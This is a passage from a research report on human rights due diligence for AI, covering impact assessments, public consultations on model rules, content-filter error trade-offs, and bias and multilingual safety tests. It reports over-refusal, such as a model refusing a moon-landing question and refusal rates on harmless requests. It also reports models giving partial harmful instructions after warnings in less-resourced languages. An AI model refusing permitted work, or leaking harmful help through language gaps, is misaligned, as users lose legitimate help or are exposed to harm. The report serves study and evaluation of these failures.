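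### Foley Hoag's assessment of Microsoft

Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) concerns the company's dealings with police and immigration authorities, not a chatbot. It followed a June 2021 shareholder resolution in which the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order that held Microsoft shares, asked the company to commission an independent assessment of its government contracts. The shareholders were worried that Microsoft's technology helped agencies abuse the rights of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Microsoft agreed to the assessment that October, and the shareholders withdrew the resolution.

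Foley Hoag, a law firm with a human rights practice, worked on the assessment from March 2022 to April 2023. Microsoft paid for it, but the firm kept control of the research and the text. Its lawyers read internal documents and interviewed Microsoft executives, investors, and people in government agencies and human rights organisations.

Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft itself caused a human rights harm. It concluded that in most cases Microsoft supplied a platform on which others built and ran their own software, which weakened its responsibility for discriminatory policing or surveillance. Microsoft's connection was closer where its consultants had helped develop a product, as they had for the New York Police Department. There, Microsoft had at least a responsibility to reduce the harm, and Foley Hoag advised it to consider helping to repair actual harms as a matter of good practice.

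In *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, the advocacy group Open MIC disputes the reasoning behind these findings. Open MIC had helped develop the resolution, and Foley Hoag had interviewed the group. Open MIC supports the recommendations but objects that Foley Hoag's lawyers cited none of the UN B-Tech Project's guidance on technology companies. The lawyers had concluded that Microsoft could "at most" be directly linked to harms from its Azure cloud services, which would leave Microsoft with no duty to provide remedy.

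The B-Tech guidance lists three questions about a company's role in a harm: whether its decisions made the harm possible, whether its design or marketing encouraged harmful use, and whether it failed to act on a risk it knew or should have known about. By these criteria, a cloud provider can contribute to a harm without writing the abusive software. Open MIC does not prove that Microsoft contributed, but it makes a good case that Foley Hoag should have worked through these questions before ruling contribution out. It similarly criticizes Foley Hoag for finding it unnecessary to assign any formal level of responsibility for apps that other firms sell through Microsoft's marketplace.

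Open MIC also rejects Foley Hoag's comparison of cloud platforms to building materials or the paper in a book. The comparison is flawed in an important way, because a steel company can't take back a beam once it is part of a bridge, while a cloud provider can switch off a service, as Microsoft did in September 2025 for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense.

The assessment's scope mattered as much as its reasoning. The resolution covered law enforcement, immigration "and other government contracts", but Foley Hoag excluded military business and specific contracts. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a 2025 briefing in support of a later shareholder proposal, counts 23 recommendations from the firm. One was that Microsoft should consider assessing its relationships with military agencies, and the briefing found no public confirmation that it had done so. An assessment of those relationships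 might not have covered Israel, since Foley Hoag was concerned with the United States, but it would have made Microsoft examine how it checks military customers.

The lawyers also found that Microsoft's teams typically followed no formal process for identifying human rights risks and that staff had few written procedures to guide them. Whatever the product, a company that relies on employees to notice and report problems will miss the ones they do not recognise.

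### Microsoft's assessment of generative AI

In 2024, Microsoft commissioned an assessment of how it develops and deploys generative AI. Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) links to an executive summary, but the company has not published the full assessment, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions against the evidence. Open MIC could challenge the legal reasoning in Foley Hoag's study page by page only because Microsoft had published that study in full.

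Microsoft commissioned another assessment in the same year to identify the most serious human rights risks across its entire business. Outside experts judged how severe each risk was, examined Microsoft's connection to it, reviewed what the company was already doing about it, and consulted stakeholders, including rightsholders. They set five priorities: accessibility, digital safety and privacy, responsible AI, labour rights and employee wellbeing, and responsible sourcing. Microsoft again published only a summary.

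Microsoft reports that the two assessments "confirmed that our policies are directed at our most salient risks" and helped it see where it could strengthen governance, expand training and consult more people. These results are plausible, but they concern the organisation rather than its products. Microsoft does not name a generative AI feature that it withdrew, delayed or redesigned because of the findings.

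### Assessment during product development

Changes recommended after launch may be expensive for the company, so some advisers try to make the assessment part of the design work. Faris Natour of the consultancy Article One described his team's process to Runyon (2026) in *Human Layer of AI*. The team first learns how the product works and what people might use it for, then identifies who could be harmed and how. It also works with the company's staff to look for misuse and test the existing safeguards, including the company's rules on whom it will sell to.

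Natour runs workshops where policy staff and engineers work through invented users and situations and agree on changes. Later sessions review progress. One client asks its teams what a "super villain" would do with the product. Consultants also hold focus groups with people the product may affect. The company often goes ahead with safeguards, or goes ahead but prepares to pull back, and rarely gets a plain yes or no.

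Since no company can study every use in depth, Natour suggests concentrating on those that could do the most harm, which may involve consequential decisions in law, employment or criminal justice. Screening for such decisions would catch a program that ranks job applicants. Alone, it would miss the photo-editing tool, because someone who uses it to make a fake nude image of a classmate isn't making that kind of decision. Companies also need to screen for physical and sexual abuse.

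The UN B-Tech Project was still preparing its own Product-Level Human Rights Due Diligence Guide in July 2026, according to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board*, which reports on a Geneva panel about building human rights into AI products. Panellists said that most AI products sold in Africa, Asia and Latin America come from elsewhere and take little account of local law, data or labour markets. The developer has often finished its due diligence before the product reaches these markets.

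Pria Chetty, director of the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, proposed writing human rights requirements into the technical and performance specifications that product teams already produce. The requirements would then apply wherever the product is used, and developers could adjust them for each place. For example, the specification for a health chatbot could require a minimum accuracy in every language its patients speak, because engineers can test accuracy more easily than a promise to be fair.

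### Whether assessments change products

To show that an assessment changed the photo-editing tool, the firm would need to provide the assessors' recommendation, a description of the original feature, the change it made, and test results from both versions. Microsoft's published assessments and Natour's account don't include these records, and Natour doesn't name the client or product.

Microsoft comes closest to showing that an assessment had an effect. It commissioned one on AI in 2018 and calls it foundational to the responsible AI programme it set up a year later. If so, the assessment helped create the internal office that now reviews hundreds of sensitive uses a year. That would be a considerable achievement, but it is a change in procedure, and the only evidence for it is Microsoft's own account.

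Microsoft also lets only approved customers use its facial recognition, its synthetic voice tool, or the full settings for its content filters on OpenAI's models. It does not attribute these limits to an impact assessment, though one might well recommend them. It says more generally that internal impact assessments inform its decisions on whether to deploy a system, and that it tracks how far it has carried out the findings of its human rights work, as it explains in *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It does not list the recommendations there or report what became of each.

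Assessments may be effective despite the lack of public proof. If a team drops a dangerous feature at the design stage, nobody outside the firm sees it, and the firm has little reason to publicize what it nearly released. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish that firm from one that filed the report and changed nothing.

Companies rarely publish human rights assessments of AI in full. In its guide to impact assessment, BSR stated that none of the many stand-alone AI assessments done for companies had been published in full. In its study of the value chain, released the same month, BSR said that a few had, and cited Foley Hoag's as an example. The difference probably depends on whether a study of cloud contracts counts as an assessment of AI. Google published only an executive summary of BSR's 2019 assessment of a tool for recognising celebrities. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of certain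 high-risk systems to assess effects on fundamental rights, but companies can choose whether to publish voluntary assessments.

Technology companies can publish such reports. Meta released a full assessment of end-to-end encryption, Ericsson one of 5G networks, and the streaming service Twitch one of its own platform. AI developers have some good reasons for caution, because a detailed report could teach people how to misuse a product, expose a customer's confidential business or endanger someone who spoke to the assessors. Open MIC asked Microsoft to publish a timetable for carrying out Foley Hoag's recommendations and to report its progress, which Microsoft could do without revealing such details.

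## Evidence from consultations with affected people and civil society

Consulting the people a product may harm is one step in an impact assessment, but companies also seek outside views at many other points. They use "consultation" for four different practices.

| Practice | Who chooses the participants | What participants do | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | The company picks doctors, lawyers or academics | Comment on a plan or rate a product | Nothing directly; staff weigh the advice |
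| Outside testing | The company picks specialists and gives them access | Try to make the system fail | How to attack the system, but not whether the company fixes it |
| Public input | The company or a survey firm recruits a sample | Vote on rules or rank answers | Sometimes the content of a rule, within limits the company sets |
| Community engagement | Ideally, the community's own organisations | Explain what could hurt them and what they want done | Whatever the company has agreed to, which could include whether to launch |

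Of the four approaches, only community engagement starts from the people at risk. In all four, the company normally makes the final decision, so participants need to hear afterwards what it did with their contributions.

### Microsoft's clinicians, testers and teenagers

Copilot Health is the part of Microsoft's chatbot where people can ask about symptoms and add their medical records. Before its release in May 2026, more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, rated its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). On a summary page, Microsoft says it "consulted" the clinicians, but the full report describes their work as human evaluation, which is more accurate because they scored a product Microsoft had already designed. Microsoft doesn't give the ratings or name any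 changes it made because of them.

Clinical experts also helped design the automated tests, and Copilot Health asks follow-up questions in line with clinical practice. For example, someone with calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. But clinicians can't speak for every patient. They can judge whether an answer is medically safe, but may know much less about what happens when the reader can't afford to see a doctor. Microsoft also did separate research with potential users from different social and economic backgrounds. It then took the sensible precaution of limiting the first release to selected American adults, to match the group it had studied.

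In July 2026, Microsoft announced an alliance for red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that the company has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, which choose their own research and owe Microsoft no results. This protects their independence, but it also means that no laboratory has to test a particular product and that Microsoft has not promised to fix what they find. Microsoft is still building a separate network of specialists to test systems directly in languages and fields that its own staff know less well. It has not yet reported a product change resulting from either the gifts or the network.

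Outside testers still tend to look for the kinds of failure the industry already recognises. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that companies and technical experts largely define what counts as an AI risk, and that treating risk as a property of the model sidelines questions of rights and remedy. For example, a tester can show that an image generator will undress a person in a photograph, but someone whose classmate has done this to their photograph is more likely to ask how to get the picture taken down.

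Microsoft has also consulted people closer to the possible harm, holding sessions with the online safety organisation Cyberlite for 131 students aged 12 to 18 in India and Singapore. The sessions were about AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. Forty percent of the students feared that dependence on AI would make them "stop thinking for themselves". The sessions produced a guide written "by teens, for teens". The guide may well be useful, but it teaches teenagers to cope with companion chatbots and does not change the chatbots themselves.

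Microsoft went further in two other exercises. It refined its policies on what its systems retain about users after a workshop on AI memory with the Center for Democracy & Technology and other experts. It also designed tools with local communities in East Africa and South Asia, including speech recognition for six Kenyan languages that can run on a mobile phone. The speech recognition is a real gain for people whose languages AI serves poorly, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it chose the participants or whether they could have turned the project down. Trade unions can at least choose their own spokespeople. In January 2026, Microsoft signed an agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions that promises workers a way to influence how AI systems are built, but it has not yet reported any resulting change.

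### The public constitution

In the most carefully documented exercise, in 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, let members of the public write a "constitution" for an AI model. Anthropic trains its models with a constitution, a list of plain-language principles that the model uses during fine-tuning to choose the better of two answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the exercise worked.

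1. A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI.
2. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or offensive entries, 275 statements remained.
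3. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it. A rule with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77, while one with 95% and 60% scores only 0.57. The cut-off was about 0.72.
4. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's principles and the other used the company's own.

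About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The researchers gave both models a standard bias test, using questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, to see whether the models fell back on stereotypes. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Both models did about equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

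The public's rules also reduced over-blocking on some questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined questions about political opinions more often, so the rules may have increased refusals in that area.

Because the two models differed only in their constitutions, the experiment is strong evidence that the constitution changed the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that public participation mattered, since Anthropic's staff might have achieved the same result by adding a few lines about impartiality and disability themselves. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

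The exercise had a small effect on a real product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. Readers can trace that principle from a public vote to a test result and then to a product on sale, which is rare. But nobody has published a comparison of Claude 3 with and without the principle, or asked disabled users whether they noticed a difference.

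*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this, since either of the two opinion groups could block a rule it disliked. But a small minority, such as stateless people, would probably be scattered across both groups and unable to block any rules. Disabled people did well because most participants were sympathetic to them. Human rights exist partly for people who can't count on that sympathy, so a popular vote can add protections to a model but should not be able to remove them.

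### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants didn't read the Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. A separate AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

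The disagreements, which are more informative than the average, clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In these areas, a rule can easily restrict too much speech or too little. OpenAI's researchers and software turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest because of principle or feasibility.

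OpenAI reported a change to its rules, but it did not test whether this changed how its models behaved. It also did not check with participants that the amendments reflected what they had meant. OpenAI chose all the prompts and admits that this shaped the answers. It also admits that its ranking model was trained on earlier data about human preferences, which may have affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Participants had to read English, which excluded many of the people whom chatbots serve worst. OpenAI did publish the data, so outsiders can examine the disagreements, and it says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

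### Which risks people notice

Public input can reveal only the risks that participants think of. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. Each participant read one of 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, most of them based on real incidents. In one, someone asks the chatbot for a recipe to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. Half the participants read only the initial situation and said what could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong, in this case that the recipe contained nuts, and judged how likely that outcome was.

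Among participants who had to imagine a failure, 27% described made-up information and 28% described an answer that was poor in some other way. They rarely mentioned deliberate abuse or the way developers collect data. People seem to notice the failures they encounter as users. The scenarios probably strengthened this pattern, because most cast the participant as the user, and few people would imagine themselves as the abuser.

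The researchers also asked who should deal with the potential harms. Participants could name more than one party.

| Who should address the harms | Share of participants who named them |
|---|---|
| Governments and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

Few participants placed the burden on users, although developers' usage policies rely heavily on them. The figures don't represent American opinion, because the participants came from an online survey platform and 93% of them had used generative AI. The few non-users in the sample raised data collection more often than the users did, so a company that surveys only its own customers will hear less about where its training data came from.

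### What civil society groups ask for

In October 2026, 80 civil society organisations, academics and technologists endorsed an open letter on human rights in AI governance. *MAP-AI Open Letter*, from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital rights groups, summarises it. The letter came from a joint project of a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and civil society groups.

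The signatories want governments to write AI rules through open processes that closely involve people from outside the industry, and they reject urgency as a reason to leave those people out. They also ask leading AI companies to commit to the UN Guiding Principles, or to carry them out more fully. They worry that warnings about future dangers will draw attention away from harms that researchers and journalists have documented for years, such as biased outputs and the exploitation of data workers. The letter is good evidence of what these groups want, but it isn't meant to show that wider participation makes products safer.

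Speakers at the UN B-Tech Project's Geneva panel complained that due diligence often ends before a product reaches new markets. Pria Chetty added that a product can comply with every rule where it was designed and "still fail the community that receives it", Research ICT Africa reports. Chetty wants communities to have workable ways to limit or withdraw consent to the use of their data. Women at the Table, a gender equality organisation, proposed making representativeness a scientific standard that a system must meet before any public body uses it.

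This is testimony from specialists, not a measurement, but the exercises described above are consistent with it. Anthropic's participants were all American, and OpenAI's had to read English. Even a national sample can miss differences within a country. Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that Jhalak Kakkar, of the same Delhi research centre, told a 2025 forum that the effects of AI differ between urban, semi-urban and rural India. Kakkar called for staff who know the local language and culture, and for sustained engagement with companies instead of single meetings.

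The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law has turned such demands into a framework for meaningful engagement, which should have a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and a visible impact. Microsoft's ratings by clinicians would fall short on visible impact, since outsiders can't see what the ratings changed. Anthropic's exercise does better because anyone can compare the two constitutions and the test results.

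Many civil society groups never take part in consultations. For *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations, asked groups about their work on all kinds of AI, including government surveillance. Only 17% said they tried to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, and about another third said they would like to. Groups lacked money and technical staff, and 38% complained that developers do not disclose how their systems work. Groups from poorer countries also described expensive travel, strict visa rules and discussions held in English. A company that invites whoever can attend will therefore hear mostly from well-funded organisations in rich countries.

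### Cost, speed and confidentiality

Developers can fairly reply that deep engagement is slow and expensive. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features in a year and could not have held community meetings about each one. OpenAI found a similar limit in an experiment. A researcher who read the participants' comments closely inferred that they would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but close reading doesn't scale to large numbers of people.

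Surveys can be quick and inexpensive. Li and colleagues recruited their 960 participants within a week and paid each $1.82, or about $1,750 in total, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. Developers therefore have little excuse for consulting nobody. To limit costs, they could use surveys for ordinary features and reserve months of work with affected groups for the few that could do severe damage, such as a tool that edits photographs of real people.

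Developers also have fair reasons for confidentiality, much the same as those for impact assessments. Kakkar added at the 2025 forum that companies may look harder for problems if finding one does not automatically lead to a penalty. But a group consulted under a non-disclosure agreement, such as a women's group, can't tell its own members whether the company listened. Companies can avoid much of this problem by consulting on a type of product before they have a design to protect, and by publishing the results after launch. Anthropic and OpenAI both released data from their exercises.

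### How to show that consultation reduces harm

None of these exercises measured whether fewer people came to harm. For example, the maker of a photo-editing tool might consult people who have found fake sexual images of themselves online, and those people might ask for a reporting form that works without an account and a block on uploading the same picture again. To show whether the consultation helped, the company would need to publish the requests, its decisions and a comparison of the tool before and after the changes, as with an impact assessment. Useful measures would include how long a picture stays up after a report, how often copies reappear, and whether victims say the process worked for them.

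The company would also need a comparison group, because complaints can fall for other reasons. It could introduce the changes in some countries a few weeks before others, provided it did not hold back a safeguard already known to work. An independent researcher should analyse the results. For rare and very serious harms, there will be too few cases for this comparison, and a documented change that passes a controlled test may be the best evidence available.

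A successful trial would show that the safeguard worked, but not that the consultation was needed, since the company's engineers might have thought of it anyway. To measure what the consultation added, the company could have staff list their planned safeguards before the first meeting, then count how many of the safeguards it adopted were not on the list.

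## Controlled tests of models and content filters

Only a test can show whether a safeguard recommended in a consultation or an impact assessment changes what the system does. In a controlled test, researchers send the same requests to several models, or send one model requests that differ in a single detail, and compare the answers. The results are evidence at the third of the four levels, better system behaviour.

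### Four layers of protection

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a nude picture of a classmate. The developer has four chances to prevent it, in this order.

1. Removal of training data. Before training, the developer searches the dataset for abusive images and private details and deletes them. Datasets are too large for people to check by hand, so the search relies on software that misses some items.
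2. Refusal training. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The model then has to generalise to requests that resemble none of the examples.
3. Prompt filter. A content filter scores the request for each kind of harm. If a score passes a threshold set by the developer, the model never receives the request.
4. Output filter. Another program checks the finished text or picture before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but it can't tell what the user will do with the result.

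All four layers rely on patterns in past examples and have little information about the person asking. A nurse and a poisoner may type the same question about a fatal dose. The layers also tend to share the same weaknesses. If the developer has few examples in Somali, for instance, refusal training and both filters will probably work worse in Somali.

A safeguard can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Lowering a filter's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so the developer needs a better filter to reduce both.

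### Why an accurate filter can block mostly harmless requests

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 9,500 abusive requests, misses 500 and blocks 99,900 harmless ones. About 91% of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests outnumber abusive ones 999 to 1.

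Laboratory tests can hide this problem. If half the requests in a test were abusive, 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

The effect on freedom of expression depends largely on whose requests make up the 99,900 mistaken blocks. One mistaken block may delay a user by half a minute, but if words such as "gay" or "Muslim" often trigger the filter, the same people will repeatedly lose access. For safety, the 500 misses may matter more than all the mistaken blocks if each is a sexual image of a real child. A developer can't choose a threshold by counting errors alone, because the errors differ greatly in severity.

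Adding a second filter changes the balance. The table assumes that both filters have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Abusive requests stopped | Abusive requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 |
| Two filters, block if either objects | 9,975 | 25 | 198,801 |
| Two filters, block only if both object | 9,025 | 975 | 999 |

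Real filters often make mistakes on the same requests, so a second one helps less than this. Still, a developer could reasonably use the "either" rule for sexual images of real people and the "both" rule for crude jokes. It could also ask the user about a doubtful request or send it to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. Closing accounts after a single flag from the one filter would be reckless, since about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

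### Headlines about a false claim

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) presents a testing method that starts from human rights, whereas most safety tests start from a list of harmful prompts. Evaluators choose a task in which a model could affect a particular right, design measures of the possible harm, and then interpret the results using the criteria of the UN Guiding Principles. The measures cover the harm's gravity, the people affected and the likelihood. Evaluators judge separately how easily someone could put the harm right, because that depends on the organisation using the model.

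The researchers chose political journalism, where newsrooms already use models to write headlines. In a September 2024 presidential debate, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers collected 14 news articles about the claim and asked five models to write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the instruction. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

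To measure the risk to access to information, the researchers sorted the headlines into three groups. About 53% explicitly called the claim false, 28% discredited it indirectly (for example, by reporting that officials denied it), and 18.5% did not correct it. The share of headlines that did not correct the claim ranged from 13.8% for Claude to 24.8% for Llama.

The researchers also counted how often the uncorrected headlines named the group under attack. Claude's referred to ethnicity most often, in 72.8% of cases, and GPT-4o's least often, in 51.9%. This comparison makes Claude look worse than it was, because it produced few uncorrected headlines. About 10% of all Claude's headlines both left the claim uncorrected and named the group, compared with at least 13% of Llama's. These shares are calculated by multiplying the two rates.

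To test for effects on freedom of thought, the researchers compared the models' headlines with the originals, using a program that places headlines on a left-right scale. The models clearly strengthened the political slant in 3% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Every model's headlines mentioned ethnicity more often than the originals did.

Raman and colleagues rated the risk to access to information as medium in gravity and likelihood but high in the number of people affected. They rated the risk to freedom of thought as high in gravity and likelihood and medium in the number of people affected. The high likelihood rating for freedom of thought is hard to accept because so few headlines changed political direction. That rating is based mostly on the frequent mentions of ethnicity, and the study did not test whether those mentions changed readers' opinions.

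The scoring also has weaknesses, since the program that sorted the headlines agreed with human labels only 79% of the time. One headline in the "no correction" group reported that a mayor was managing a growing Haitian population "amid Springfield controversy", which doesn't repeat the claim about pets. The study covered only one event, in English. According to the paper, this limit is acceptable because a company using the method needs to know about its own product, not AI in general. The method's strength is that a newsroom could repeat the test with its own articles before choosing a model.

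### An examination in human rights law

In the second evaluation, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know human rights law and can reason about it, because people increasingly ask them for legal advice. The pilot covers only the right to water. One scenario describes an informal settlement where communal taps are often dry and private boreholes sell unsafe water at extortionate prices. In one version, the state has put industrial projects ahead of the settlement's water supply.

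Each model answered multiple-choice questions about what kind of failure had occurred and which legal rule applied. It then ranked several rules by authority and relevance and proposed remedies. The pass mark for ranking was strict; with five rules, for example, a model could put only one pair in the wrong order. A program measured how close each proposed remedy was in meaning to a reference answer. The researchers planned five runs of each question and averaged the results.

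| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the failure, first question | 52% | 47% | 54% | 39% |
| Identify the failure, second question | 68% | 60% | 71% | 52% |
| Choose the right rule | 72% | 77% | 77% | 49% |
| Rank the rules | 23% | 18% | 24% | 3% |
| Propose remedies | 55% | 52% | 63% | 53% |
| Overall | 54% | 51% | 58% | 34% |

The three commercial models were better at choosing a rule from a list than at recognising what had gone wrong. That could mislead a tenant or a campaigner, because an answer that cites a real treaty looks reliable even if it misreads the case. Companies also have reason not to let a model carry out an impact assessment unsupervised.

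The other scores are less informative. Thais and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking task hardly tests whether models can apply law to facts, and they are replacing it. For remedies, two people rated 40 answers to calibrate the program, but their pass-or-fail verdicts agreed barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The differences between models on remedies therefore mean little. Human rights experts reviewed six of the nine scenarios and mostly found them realistic. The other three were not reviewed because too many volunteers dropped out.

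A model could pass this examination and still generate a fake nude image of a classmate when a user asks for one, since being able to state the law doesn't ensure that a system follows it. Neither evaluation compared a model with and without a particular safeguard, so neither can show that a safeguard reduced a risk.

### Weaker protection in less-resourced languages

Developers have far less text to train on in some languages than in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) measured the consequences for Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. Dahir sent 100 harmful requests, in English and in Somali, to four small models that anyone can download. A Claude model sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear text, and Dahir, a native speaker, checked a sample.

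| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Harmful help in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 91% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 81% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 71% | 4% |

The models refused far fewer harmful requests in Somali, mostly because they produced nonsense, text in the wrong language or answers to a different question. Of the 30 Somali answers that counted as harmful help, only nine were coherent Somali, and all nine came from Gemma. Dahir also tried 50 harmless requests. Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% of them and the other three models to 2% or fewer, while Aya refused 34%. Somali speakers thus lost some of the models' protection and nearly all of their usefulness. The four models date from 2024, but developers can still build cheap local apps on models like these.

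A test that counts only harmful answers can make a model look safer when it is only failing to give usable answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that the average harm rate of four small models fell from 64% in English to 53% across four less-resourced languages. But of 200 "non-harmful" answers from the small models that the researchers examined in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were real refusals. About half were unusable or avoided the request because of the language. Among larger open models and commercial models, real refusals made up 70% to 91% of the answers examined in every language.

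Poor language skills do not explain every failure. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in less-resourced languages, even though their internal activity could still be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Developers may be able to fix such a model by strengthening the link between detecting a harmful request and refusing it, but a model that can barely write Somali needs better language training first.

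*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports smaller gaps between languages. Government institutes and offices, led by Singapore, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Human reviewers checked whether answers were safe and relevant. One model averaged 85% acceptable answers and the other 74%, and every language came within about 10% to 15% of English. Resistance to jailbreaking was the weakest area, at around 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. In some languages, the models gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

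These models were larger than Dahir's, and most of the languages have far more digital text than Somali. Together, the evidence suggests a moderate gap for large models in widely used languages and a severe one for small models in languages they handle poorly. A developer that has tested its safeguards only in English has no basis for promising the same protection in other languages.

### Caste and other bias in outputs

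Refusal rates don't measure bias in the answers a model gives. Caste, a hereditary hierarchy in South Asia, is a useful case to study because the usual safety tests follow American and European categories and largely ignore it, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026). Brahmins are at the top of the hierarchy, and Dalits, whom other castes long treated as "untouchable", are at the bottom.

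The best-controlled test, *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026), examined how models rate candidates for arranged marriage. It took 200 anonymised profiles from an Indian matrimonial site and made 25 versions of each, changing only caste and income. Five models rated each candidate from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The differences in ratings between castes therefore came from the caste label.

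All five models' ratings varied by caste, though only faintly for Qwen and most steeply for Gemini. Matches within a caste were rated up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, whose ratings fell as the distance in the hierarchy grew. Dalits received an additional penalty. BharatGPT, a model built for India, also gave them lower ratings, so local training alone did not remove the bias.

Naik and colleagues told each model to answer from the viewpoint of a 25-year-old who "comes from a traditional family", so the models may have been predicting prejudice rather than recommending it. That is a fair defence when a chatbot is answering a sociologist, but it would not excuse a matchmaking service that sorted candidates by the ratings, because Dalits would disappear from the top of the list either way.

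The Center for the Study of Organized Hate tested Grok, Gemini and Claude on more ordinary tasks. When asked to name the head of a research laboratory, every model chose a surname associated with dominant castes. Manual scavenging is the illegal but persistent practice of removing human waste by hand. For a person doing this work, Grok chose a surname tied to communities that have been forced into it. Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" when polishing an email from "a Dalit researcher". Claude deleted the word from one biography but kept it in another, and Grok kept it more often. The Center doesn't give the number of prompts, so these examples can't be used to estimate error rates.

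The deletions affect expression as well as equality, because many people use the word "Dalit" as a political identity. A similar case led to an *MIT Technology Review* investigation, which The Living Library excerpts. An academic named Singha asked ChatGPT to improve a fellowship application, and it replaced his surname with "Sharma", a privileged-caste name. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *India ChatGPT perpetua i pregiudizi di casta* reports that GPT-5 chose the stereotyped answer for about three-quarters of the 105 sentences testers gave it to complete.

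Developers can reduce the biases they measure. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI found 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution also reduced bias. But reducing political bias doesn't also reduce caste bias, and developers that never test for caste bias can't measure progress on it.

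### Over-blocking of speech about minorities and politics

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 downloadable models, many of them from earlier generations, and found almost no relationship between how often a model refused harmless requests and how safe it was (a correlation of −0.03, where 0 means none). This suggests that over-blocking is not simply a consequence of making models safer.

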